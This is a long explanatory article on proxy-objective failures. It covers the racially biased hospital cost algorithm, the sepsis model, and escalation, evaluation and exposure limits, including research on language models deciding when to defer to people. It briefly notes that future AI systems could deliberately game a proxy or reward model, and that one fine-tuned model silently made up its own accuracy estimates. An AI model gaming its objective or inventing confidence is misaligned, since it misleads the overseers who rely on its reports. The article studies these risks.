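# Selective human escalation, cascading evaluation and bounded exposure as defences against proxy-objective failures

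## How a system can hit its measure and miss its goal, and what the three defences do

People build most automated decision systems around something they can measure. A hospital that wants to find its neediest patients doesn't record need itself, so its software predicts a recorded quantity that roughly tracks need. The measurable quantity is called the proxy objective. The goal is what the people who deploy the system, or who live with its decisions, want from it. A proxy-objective failure occurs when the system does well on the proxy objective but misses or harms the goal. Deployers can catch or contain such failures in three broad ways: sending some cases to people, testing the system in stages of increasing realism, and limiting what it may do on its own.

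### Predicting cost to find need

The hospital example is real. Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to rank candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them. Researchers usually have to guess how commercial algorithms work, but this team had the tool's inputs and scores, the outcome its maker had trained it to predict, and the patients' medical records.

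The data covered 6,079 primary-care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race) to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave the primary-care doctor some background on the case and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

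The researchers then compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at any given score. Spending differed little between the two groups. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The tool worked as a forecast of spending, but any accurate forecast of spending would understate Black patients' illness, because they generated $1,801 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute this difference to unequal access to care and to how patients and the health system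 deal with each other.

The study's best-known figure, that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, though readers often take it for the effect of retraining the tool on a better outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues took the white patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the white patient was healthier, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. When they trained new models on different labels (a label is the outcome that a model learns to predict), the change was smaller. In the highest-scoring 3%, the Black share was 14.1% with total cost as the label, 21.0% with the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. The simulation probably produced a higher share partly because it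 used the patients' recorded health, which a model has to predict.

Changing the label from cost to health nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, with little loss of overall accuracy. The health-trained model's top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending and 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 16.5% and 10.5% for the cost-trained model's. Someone choosing between the models on ordinary measures of predictive quality could have justified either. The maker later repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and again found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores, with 48,772 more active chronic conditions. Using a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

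### Noise, strong optimisation and gaming

Writers on this subject usually start from Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The law covers several mechanisms that call for different responses.

The mildest is noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height goes with ability but does not settle it, so the tallest recruits will on average be less good than their height suggests. A simple model shows by how much. Let V be a candidate's true value, E an independent error, and P = V + E the proxy that the selector sees, with V and E both normally distributed around zero. The expected value of a candidate whose proxy score is p is then

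E[V | P = p] = p × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

where E[…] with brackets stands for an average and var for variance, the usual measure of spread. The formula follows from two facts. For normal variables, the best estimate of V from P is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V and P divided by the variance of P. And since the error is independent of the value, that covariance is just var(V), while the variance of P is the sum of the two variances.

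If value and error vary equally, the slope is one half, and a candidate scoring 3 is worth 1.5 on average, with the other 1.5 due to luck. If the error has three times the variance of the value, the same candidate is worth 0.75. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so a selector with no other information should still take the top scorer but expect less than the score suggests. For this reason, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the noisy case hardly counts as an instance of Goodhart's law, since the statistical relation between proxy and goal still holds among the top scores. *Embedded Agency* ranks it as the easiest kind to beat, by applying Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying each score by the slope.

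The cost algorithm's errors depend on which group a patient belongs to, whereas the formula assumes that errors are unrelated to who the candidate is. Suppose two groups are equally ill on average, but the error averages zero in one and −d in the other because the second group gets less care for the same illness. At a score of p, members of the second group have an expected need of (p + d) times the slope, so the gap between the groups at equal scores is d times the slope. This gap exists at every score, even if nobody has searched for extreme scores or cheated. Shrinking all scores by the same factor does not change it. Removing it requires measuring need another way, as the researchers did with the medical records.

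A proxy can also work well in ordinary use but fail under strong optimisation (a hard search for whatever scores highest), for example because of rare, very large errors. If one measurement in ten thousand is wildly too high, a search through a hundred candidates will seldom include such an error. A search through a million will include about a hundred, and they will all score at the top. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this effect in the same additive model. The effect is weak when the errors are normally distributed. When they follow a power law (a distribution in which huge values are rare but not negligible) with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so past some point a better score means a worse outcome.

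*When is Goodhart catastrophic* reaches a similar result, but a reviewer of that post fairly objected that the approach treats goal and error as independent. This seems implausible, since people usually worry about Goodhart's law precisely because the proxy behaves differently in different settings. *Embedded Agency* describes this other route to failure, in which optimisation pushes the system outside the range where anyone observed the correlation, and the correlation may not hold there. For example, height predicts basketball ability among ordinary tall people, but a search for the tallest person alive may well find someone whose height comes from a disease. The correlation can break down abruptly, which makes this failure harder to anticipate than noise. For a deployer, both accounts imply that good results under mild optimisation are weak evidence of how the system will perform under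 strong optimisation.

Gaming requires someone with different aims and a reason to corrupt a proxy that was otherwise sound. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of aspiring players who can lie about their height once they know that scouts select on it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use "proxy gaming" differently, for an AI system that optimises a flawed objective to an extreme degree, which is closer to the breakdown under strong optimisation. The two meanings overlap, because a capable enough system can itself manipulate the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do this on purpose, but calls it entirely plausible that later systems would, and warns that its measured trends might then stop holding.

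In the fourth entry of the standard taxonomy, by Manheim and Garrabrant, proxy and goal may be related without the one causing the other, so changing the proxy does not change the goal, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this failure should look much like noise in its experiments. Medical spending is partly similar, because a hospital can change what it spends on a patient without changing how ill the patient was to begin with.

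### What each defence acts on

Selective escalation works case by case, sending some cases to a person and leaving the rest to the system. The escalation threshold is the level of confidence or stakes at which a case goes to a person. A sensible threshold weighs the harm a mistake would do against the time a person would spend on the case. Many escalation rules rely on the system's stated confidence, so they work only as well as that confidence is calibrated. In a well-calibrated system, stated confidence matches accuracy, so 90% of the cases given 90% confidence turn out right. But calibration is always relative to a particular outcome. The cost algorithm was well calibrated on cost for both groups, so its confidence would have given an escalation rule no basis for singling out the Black patients whose needs it underestimated.

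The hospital had people in the process, and the algorithm's maker cited this in its defence. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such cases, names the maker as Optum. The company said it appreciated the researchers' work but considered their conclusion "misleading", because the cost model was one of many elements in selecting patients and the doctor's expertise was the most important. According to another report in the archive, New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

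Enrolment records allow a test of the company's claim. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolment without judgement by drawing patients at random within each band of scores, at the hospital's real enrolment rate for that band, and got 18.3%. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the effect, since the difference between the two figures is not statistically significant (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. The comparison does not fully isolate the doctors' judgement, because eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrolment. Still, very little of the correction that expertise was supposed to provide reached the patients.

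Automation bias, the tendency of human reviewers to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, may be part of the explanation, though the study did not test for it. The design of the process also matters, because the software decided which files reached a doctor. Patients below the 55th percentile did not come up for review however ill they were, so doctors who saw only the files they were sent could not discover who had been left out.

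Random audits address that gap. People check cases drawn by chance, regardless of the system's confidence, so a mistake made with high confidence is as likely to be checked as one made with low confidence. For the audit to be useful, the auditor has to judge cases against the goal, and someone has to combine the results. Comparing predicted with actual spending in a random sample of patients would have revealed no problem with the cost algorithm. Even an auditor who judged against the goal could not see a difference of one chronic condition between two group averages in any single patient's file.

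Another hospital tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, also ran for a long time because its users could not see its average performance. It raises an alert when a patient may be developing sepsis. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals deployed the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. An outside validation on 38,455 hospitalisations then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses worked with the alerts every day but, as the review notes, saw them one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's performance across a population. Revealing such a fault need not take a huge sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* examined the cost problem using a race-balanced set of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data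 available, and reports that this was enough to identify the label with the least racial distortion.

Cascading evaluation tests the whole system before its wider release, in a sequence that runs from cheap, artificial tests to expensive, realistic ones. The system must pass each test to reach the next. An early test is usually offline, using recorded data so that the system's output affects nobody. A late one is a ramp-up, in which the deployer raises the share of real cases the system handles in steps, with a check at each. The sepsis model went through this sequence in the wrong order, because its broad release came before the independent test on recorded admissions.

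*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional offline validity test would have cleared the cost algorithm, because cost is reliable and well measured and the model predicted it well. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* holds that a pre-deployment audit of the proxy, which linked claims to clinical data and checked calibration in each group, would have exposed the problem. Both can be right, because the first test checks the model against cost, while the second uses clinical data, which are much closer to the goal. Both judgements were made in hindsight, but the second is well supported, since the 2019 study was very nearly such an audit, run on records that a hospital already held. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* also identifies a limit of offline testing. Even a fair allocation of places can lead to unequal enrolment, because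 patients still have to be reachable, trust the offer, share a language with the staff and find their way through the system. Only deployment shows who actually enrols. People also begin to game a score only once it is deployed, so records from before the release contain no attempts to influence it.

Bounded exposure limits the damage from failures that the other defences miss. The deployer restricts the actions that the system may take without a person, by number, size, kind or reversibility. A hard stop is such a limit, enforced outside the system, that blocks an action or halts operation regardless of what the system outputs. Unlike the other defences, bounded exposure works even if nobody knows what is wrong with the proxy. For example, a cap on trade size holds whether the fault lies in noise, an over-optimised score or a competitor's trick.

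Bounded exposure needs a limit on the right thing. The cost algorithm harmed people it failed to select, so a cap on automatic enrolments would not have helped them. A limit on how many patients the software ranked, or on how many hospitals used it before somebody compared its scores with clinical records, would have kept down the number of overlooked patients.

### How many cases it takes to see a rare harm

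The rule of three can help decide how tight such a limit should be. After n cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To derive this, suppose a system fails on each case independently with a fixed probability q. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Three hundred cases without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and three thousand with a rate of 0.1%.

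A deployer can also use the rule to estimate how long a rare harm can stay hidden. If a harm occurs in one case in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of it appearing at least once. That takes 300 days at 100 cases a day, and three days at 10,000 a day. The table also shows what happens if people then need another two weeks to recognise the harm and switch the system off.

| Cases per day | Days to a 95% chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms by then | Average further harms during a 14-day delay |
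|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

The third column is the same in every row because a limit on volume does not make any single case safer. The system does as much harm over 30,000 cases at a slow pace as at a fast one. As the last column shows, the limit reduces the harm done while people are still working out that something is wrong, and the reduction grows with the delay. The limit also reduces the harm from underestimating the failure rate. If the true rate is one in ten, the first day brings about 10 harms at the low volume and 1,000 at the high one. But a tight limit also slows learning, as the second column shows. A deployer who holds a system to 100 cases a day will wait most of a year to find out about a one-in-10,000 problem.

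The calculation also assumes that harms are noticed. A crash or a large trading loss usually is, but the patients whom the cost algorithm passed over did not appear in any list of incidents. When harms can go unnoticed, n counts only the cases that somebody has checked against the goal, so the speed of learning depends on how many cases are audited, whatever the total volume. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and its owner audits a random 1% of them. With 100 cases checked a day, it again takes 300 days to have a 95% chance of finding a harm that occurs in one in 10,000 cases. By then the system has handled three million cases and done harm in about 300 of them. If an owner raises the volume a hundredfold but audits the same number of cases a day, the system does about a hundred times as much harm and the owner finds it no sooner.

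Bounding the failure rate for a subgroup requires even more checked cases. Black patients made up about 12% of the observations in the 2019 study. With that mix, about 3,600 of 30,000 checked cases would concern Black patients. If the checks found no failures, they would bound the failure rate for Black patients at about one in 1,200, more than eight times looser than the bound for all patients.

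Finally, q has to stay constant. It may do so if the proxy is merely noisy and the mix of cases does not change. It will change if the deployer starts to search harder for high scores, or if applicants, sellers or patients learn what raises the score. A clean run of 30,000 cases from before such a change is poor evidence about the next 30,000, so the count has to start again.

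## When language models must act or escalate

A language model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks through software, must decide at every step whether to act, for example by approving a loan or deleting a comment, or to stop and ask a person. If nobody has given it a rule, the decision depends on its estimate of its own accuracy and on how high that estimate must be before it acts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured both quantities in eight language models. This section first explains the cost rule, which gives the right decision, so that their results can be compared with it.

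### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the system's decision is right, C the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. Acting then costs (1 − p) × C on average. Escalating costs c, plus whatever the reviewer's own mistakes cost. If reviewers get a fraction q of cases wrong, that is q × C. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C > c + q × C

and dividing by C turns this into a threshold on confidence:

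p < 1 − c/C − q

Suppose an error carries a loss of 50 and a review carries a loss of 2. With perfect reviewers, the system should escalate whenever p, its probability of being correct, is below 0.96. If reviewers err 2% of the time, the expected loss from a review rises to 3 (2 for the time and 1 for the expected mistakes), and the threshold drops to 0.94. The system should therefore send fewer cases to less reliable reviewers.

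The relevant q is the reviewers' error rate on the cases that reach them, which are usually harder than average. If the system is 90% accurate on some type of case and reviewers err on 8% of the same cases, the expected loss is 5 for acting and 6 for escalating. Automation bias also reduces the benefit of review. If reviewers accept the system's answer without checking it half the time and are always right otherwise, a review removes only half of the expected error. Escalating is then worthwhile only when half of (1 − p) × 50 exceeds 2, which means when p is below 0.92.

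DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use the version without q. They prove that, for a calibrated system, 1 − c/C is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, because acting becomes cheaper than escalating above that point. They also prove that a constant bias in the system's confidence raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. A system that overstates its accuracy by 5 percentage points and uses the 0.96 threshold will escalate only when its true accuracy is below 0.91. It will therefore act on a case with a true p of 0.92, at an expected cost of 4, when escalating to a perfect reviewer would have cost 2.

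Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that decides partway through an answer whether to hand the task to another agent. In his analysis, the calibration of the agent's running estimate of success limits the excess cost. Improving calibration helps more than refining the routing rule, and the most important failure is a confident but wrong prediction.

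### What eight models did

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju built their tasks from records of human decisions. In four of the tasks, the models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking, whether a lender had approved an application, whether crowd workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user had rated higher. The fifth task, which the abstract calls autonomous driving, consists of dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey about whom a car should save in a crash. It tests moral judgement and has little to do with driving. The researchers report it only in an appendix.

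Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a scenario and a "signal" showing how well a simple decision tree predicted such cases (for instance, that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700). It then made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers ran 250 scenarios per condition, or 50 when they switched on extended reasoning.

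Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, though some curves were uneven. To summarise each model in one number, the researchers fitted a straight line to its escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%, which they call the implicit threshold.

| Family | Model and implicit threshold | Model and implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano, 91% | GPT-5-mini, 53% |
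| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B, 56% | Qwen3.5-397B, 81% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B, above 100% | Llama 4 Maverick, 92% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B, 85% | Mixtral 8x7B, above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts that the model would escalate more than half of its cases even at perfect accuracy. Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious than the smaller one.

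Under the cost rule, without reviewer error, a threshold of 53% is right when a mistake costs about 2.1 times as much as a review, and a threshold of 92% is right when it costs 12.5 times as much. In the example above, a mistake cost 25 times as much as a review, which calls for a threshold of 96%. Six of the eight models would act too readily in that job, and the other two would send most of the work to people, however accurate the models were. These numbers will become outdated as developers replace the models, but a deployer has no reason to assume that a replacement will have the right threshold.

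The researchers removed the signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of cases without the signal, and also 30% when the signal puts accuracy at 85%, its implied self-estimate is 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, though actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80% for all of them. The measure is indirect, and if a model's escalation rate both rises and falls as the stated accuracy increases, more than one accuracy can match the same rate. Individual estimates are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

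A model can look well calibrated on average and still misjudge itself badly on particular cases. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% nearly matched its actual 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. The models' confidence was also largely unrelated to how often they escalated. Mixtral 8x7B was very overconfident and still escalated most cases, while GPT-5-mini acted readily although it was underconfident in most conditions.

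On the Moral Machine dilemmas, the six models tested escalated 68% to 100% of cases, and the signal made little difference. The researchers read this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no correct answer. The models might be responding to the kind of decision as well as to their odds of being right. But their predictions matched the recorded choices only 61% to 70% of the time even with the signal, so low accuracy could explain much of the escalation.

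### What improved the decisions

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, so the best policy was to act only when the chance of being right was above 75%. They scored each decision by whether the model had picked the option with the lower expected loss, given the accuracy for that type of case.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
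| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. More reasoning alone didn't help either, because the model predicted better but escalated less. GPT-5-mini gained from each change separately, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely. With the changes combined, GPT-5-mini still got one decision in eight wrong, and Qwen got one in five wrong.

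Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The training covered three of the datasets and cost ratios from 2 to 50. Afterwards the model made the right choice every time on all four main tasks, except on one wording of the hotel task, where it scored 98.3%. The four tasks included the film task, which it had not seen in training.

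That result is less impressive than it looks, because the signal supplied p and the model only had to do some short arithmetic. When the researchers removed the signal, accuracy on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84%. The model still followed its trained steps correctly, but it made up a value for p, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact value matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning can teach a model to apply an escalation rule, but somebody still has to supply a trustworthy estimate of p. Readers can't tell from the written reasoning whether the estimate was invented.

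### Learning when the expert is better

The cost rule as written uses one reviewer error rate for all cases, but experts are better at some cases than at others. In learning to defer, developers train a predictive model and a routing rule together, so that the routing takes account of where the human expert does better. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, which comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

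The system has a classifier, which predicts a label, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that prediction or ask the expert. The loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it hands over. The best possible rejector then defers a case whenever

P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(classifier's best label is right on this case)

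which is the cost rule with free reviews and a q that varies from case to case. If the classifier is 80% likely to be right about a blurred scan and the radiologist 70%, the system should keep it. If the figures for another scan are 95% and 99%, it should defer. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would get both wrong.

Training can't minimise this loss directly, because the loss jumps between right and wrong and gives the optimiser no slope to follow, so developers use a smooth substitute. They give the classifier one extra output, "defer". For each training example, they raise the score of the true label, and if the expert got that example right, they raise the score of "defer" too. The training set therefore needs to contain the expert's answers as well as the true labels.

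Most of this work treats the expert as always available and equally good all day. Recent papers drop these assumptions one at a time.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue, so sending a case to an expert has the further cost of making later cases wait. The best threshold is one minus the ratio of a deferral's full marginal cost to the cost of an error, and it falls as the queue grows. In the experiments, an error cost 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03 per case. A new question arrived every round, but the expert finished a review in only 35% of rounds. By the paper's formula, waiting costs lower the threshold from 0.75 to at most about 0.69, even when the queue is empty. The queue holds eight cases, and when it is full, any further answers go out unreviewed. A similar overflow has happened in practice, in the queue for remote help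 to a fleet of driverless cars. The model also assumes that experts are always right, so it probably overstates the value of a review.

Their system also faces a learning problem, because it gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If a few lucky early reviews make a confidence level look reliable, a system that uses the plain average will stop sending those cases to the expert and never correct its mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so the system keeps sending cases until the evidence is solid. This matters because a model's apparent certainty can be a poor guide to its accuracy. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, they had models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as the confidence. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two Qwen models was right 79% of the time and the smaller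 one 68%. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the actual accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best learning policy.

*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual way of training a system to defer to experts can make it worse as experts are added, even though the system could ignore the weaker ones. When simulated experts, each good at five breeds of dog, were added to an image classifier, overall accuracy fell even though the experts collectively knew more. The standard loss adds a "defer" term for every expert who got an example right, which leaves the true label with a smaller share of the total. In effect, training divides each label's probability by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose the best label has a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3. With one expert who is 75% accurate, the gap between them shrinks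 from 0.30 to about 0.17. With ten such experts it shrinks to about 0.035, and a gap that small is hard for a classifier to learn. The paper's remedy is to count only one expert per training example, the one the system currently rates highest among those who were right.

Experts also tire. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their own system tracks the expert's accuracy over time and decides more cases itself when that accuracy drops. On an image-labelling task, it raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on whose decline in accuracy the simulated expert copied. On chest X-rays, it raised a standard score of ranking quality (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.79 to 0.84. These results are promising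 but mostly artificial, since the X-ray expert was also simulated and the researchers exaggerated its fatigue so that the methods would differ visibly. When they replayed real answers from three image annotators, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With 200 answers per person, the 0.8-point gain could be chance.

In these designs, overload and fatigue both lead the system to handle more cases without escalating them. This saves money as long as its estimate of p is sound. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that it also reduces human oversight when the model is the one making the mistakes.

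### Guarantees from a limited number of human checks

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, a deployer can test it against human judgements before relying on it. Two recent methods derive formal guarantees from such tests.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, studies language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model, and then, if necessary, to a stronger one still. If no model is confident enough, the system abstains. The method estimates a model's confidence by showing it a few example judgements from each of several human annotators, having it imitate each annotator in turn, and measuring how much the imitations agree.

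They set the thresholds on a sample of a few hundred human preferences. Starting from a very strict threshold, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases it would accept, then calculate the highest plausible disagreement rate. If this upper bound is within the user's tolerance, they loosen the threshold a little and repeat until the bound exceeds the tolerance. For a tolerance of 10% and a confidence of 90%, 22 judgements without a disagreement would be enough to pass, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Each disagreement raises the number needed.

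On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 handled 17.5% of those judgements. GPT-4 alone, with its stated probabilities taken at face value, met the target in 0.1% of splits. The cascade's cost depended on the number of imitated annotators. With one, it cost about two-thirds as much as running GPT-4 once on everything, but with five it cost nearly three times as much, for slightly better coverage.

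The guarantee assumes that the human-labelled sample comes from the same population as the later cases. Jung and colleagues tested one breach of this assumption by setting thresholds on some chatbots' output and applying them to others', and the target was still met in over 90% of runs. The guarantee also treats the majority preference of human annotators as correct. People disagreed more about the pairs on which the system abstained, but the system does not abstain when most people share a preference, even if they prefer the worse answer.

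Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, certify a whole delegation rule. One model writes an answer and another scores it, and the first model revises the answer until the score passes a threshold or the rounds run out. Answers that pass go out without review, and people handle the rest. Each combination of threshold and round limit is a candidate rule. Before deployment, experts mark answers from a pilot run as acceptable or not. For each candidate, Cho and Sun calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if its true error rate were at the maximum tolerated. They approve the candidate only if that probability is very small, after correcting for testing many candidates. They then choose the approved rule that automates the most work. The error rate among released answers stays within the tolerated maximum with a probability that the user sets.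 If no candidate passes, everything goes to people.

A test of this method used 8,495 questions about financial reports, with an error tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 90%. Simple rules that released an answer after several high scores in a row automated 77% to 87% of the work, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. The certified rules had an error rate of about 1.2% but automated much less. With 1,000 expert checks, the method certified a rule in only 3 of 30 trials, so it automated 2.5% of the work on average. With 5,000 checks, the average rose to 24%.

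So many checks are necessary partly because only some of them are relevant to any one rule. In this set-up, a strict rule that allows all ten rounds passes with 88 checked answers and no errors, or with 128 and one error. But experts also had to check answers that only the looser rules would have released. The number of checks also depends on the margin between a rule's true error rate and the tolerance. Cho and Sun prove that it must grow with the inverse square of this margin, whatever method the deployer uses. In their simulations, cutting the margin from five points to one raised the number of checks needed from 600 to 16,300.

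At 24% automation, it takes about 20,700 tasks to save as much reviewing time as 5,000 checks use, assuming each check takes as long as a review and yields no usable work. That is reasonable for a large, steady stream of similar questions, but not for a small or changing one. The guarantee holds only if the pilot tasks are drawn independently from the same population as the later tasks and the writing and scoring models stay unchanged. Replacing either model with a newer one voids the guarantee. It also treats the expert's judgement as the standard of quality. The case study used an automatic grader and a review of the sources instead of live experts, so the costs and mistakes of real reviewers are still untested.

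### Confident about the wrong outcome

All of these methods define "right" as matching a label. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the recorded decision as the label, so a model that perfectly imitated a lender's past approvals would count as perfectly accurate even if the lender had been turning away good borrowers. The cost rule requires the probability of serving the goal, but when the label is a poor proxy for that goal, p is only the probability of matching the label.

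For a yes-or-no decision, let d be the share of cases of a given type in which the proxy label and the goal label disagree. A decision can be right by one label and wrong by the other only in those cases, so the probability of being right by the proxy and the probability of being right by the goal can differ by up to d. The system's confidence gives no information about d, because its training data never included the goal. Better calibration and more training data make p a more accurate estimate for the proxy label, but they don't change d.

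The health-care algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for need provides an example. Suppose it predicts with 98% confidence that a patient will not be among the expensive ones, and this confidence is perfectly calibrated. With the costs used earlier and reviewers who err 2% of the time, the threshold is 0.94, so the system leaves the patient out without review. Now suppose that one in ten such patients is ill enough to need a place but will spend little because they have trouble getting care. Leaving the patient out is then wrong at least 10% of the time, for an expected cost of at least 5, compared with 3 for a review. The case should have gone to a reviewer, but the system's output could not have shown this.

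A system that learns to defer could make the problem worse. If developers trained it with spending as the true label, a doctor who identified a sick patient with low future costs would count as wrong. The system would learn that the doctor is unreliable on such patients and would decide their cases instead of deferring them.

The formal guarantees depend on what the human checkers judge. If they compared predictions with actual spending, either method could certify the algorithm. If they judged need from medical records, the algorithm would have a real chance of failing the same tests, because the labels would come from outside the system. Even then, the certificate would cover only the average error rate. With a tolerance of 5%, a group that makes up 12% of the released decisions could have an error rate of nearly 42% without breaking the limit, if all other decisions were correct. A deployer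 who cares about that group has to test it separately.

Some triggers for review, such as the stakes of the decision, do not depend on the system's confidence and could still have fired. A stakes trigger has to bypass p altogether, for instance by sending a nurse the file of every patient the software leaves out who had a recent emergency admission for heart failure. Raising the error cost in the cost rule isn't enough. If reviewers err 2% of the time, the threshold can never rise above 0.98, however high the error cost is set, so the rule would still let the 98% case through. The stakes also need their own measure, because a hospital that ranked them by predicted spending would miss the same patients again.

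Random audits cover cases at every confidence level, so they supply the labels that Saketos and colleagues' system never gets for the answers it accepts. If one in ten of the confidently excluded patients needed a place, an audit of 29 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one who did. Audits also take up the time of the reviewers who handle ordinary escalations. If the confidence threshold for escalation falls as the queue grows, the cases with the highest confidence lose their review first, so a deployer has to reserve time for auditing them or those audits will stop in busy periods.

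Disagreement with an independent measure is the escalation trigger that best fits this algorithm. The hospital held diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills, so it could have flagged every patient with a low predicted cost and many active chronic conditions. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the hospital would have flagged them more often, even if no one had suspected a racial disparity. A second model trained on spending would not have helped, even if its design were very different. A cascade of model judges that all approximate the same human preferences has the same limitation.

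Even clinical records are only partly independent of spending. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has low bills, few recorded diagnoses and few blood tests. The people with the least access to care could therefore look both low-cost and healthy, and comparing the two measures would not flag them. A random audit could still catch these cases, but only if the auditor examined the patient as well as the file.

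## Breast screening that sends high-risk images to two radiologists

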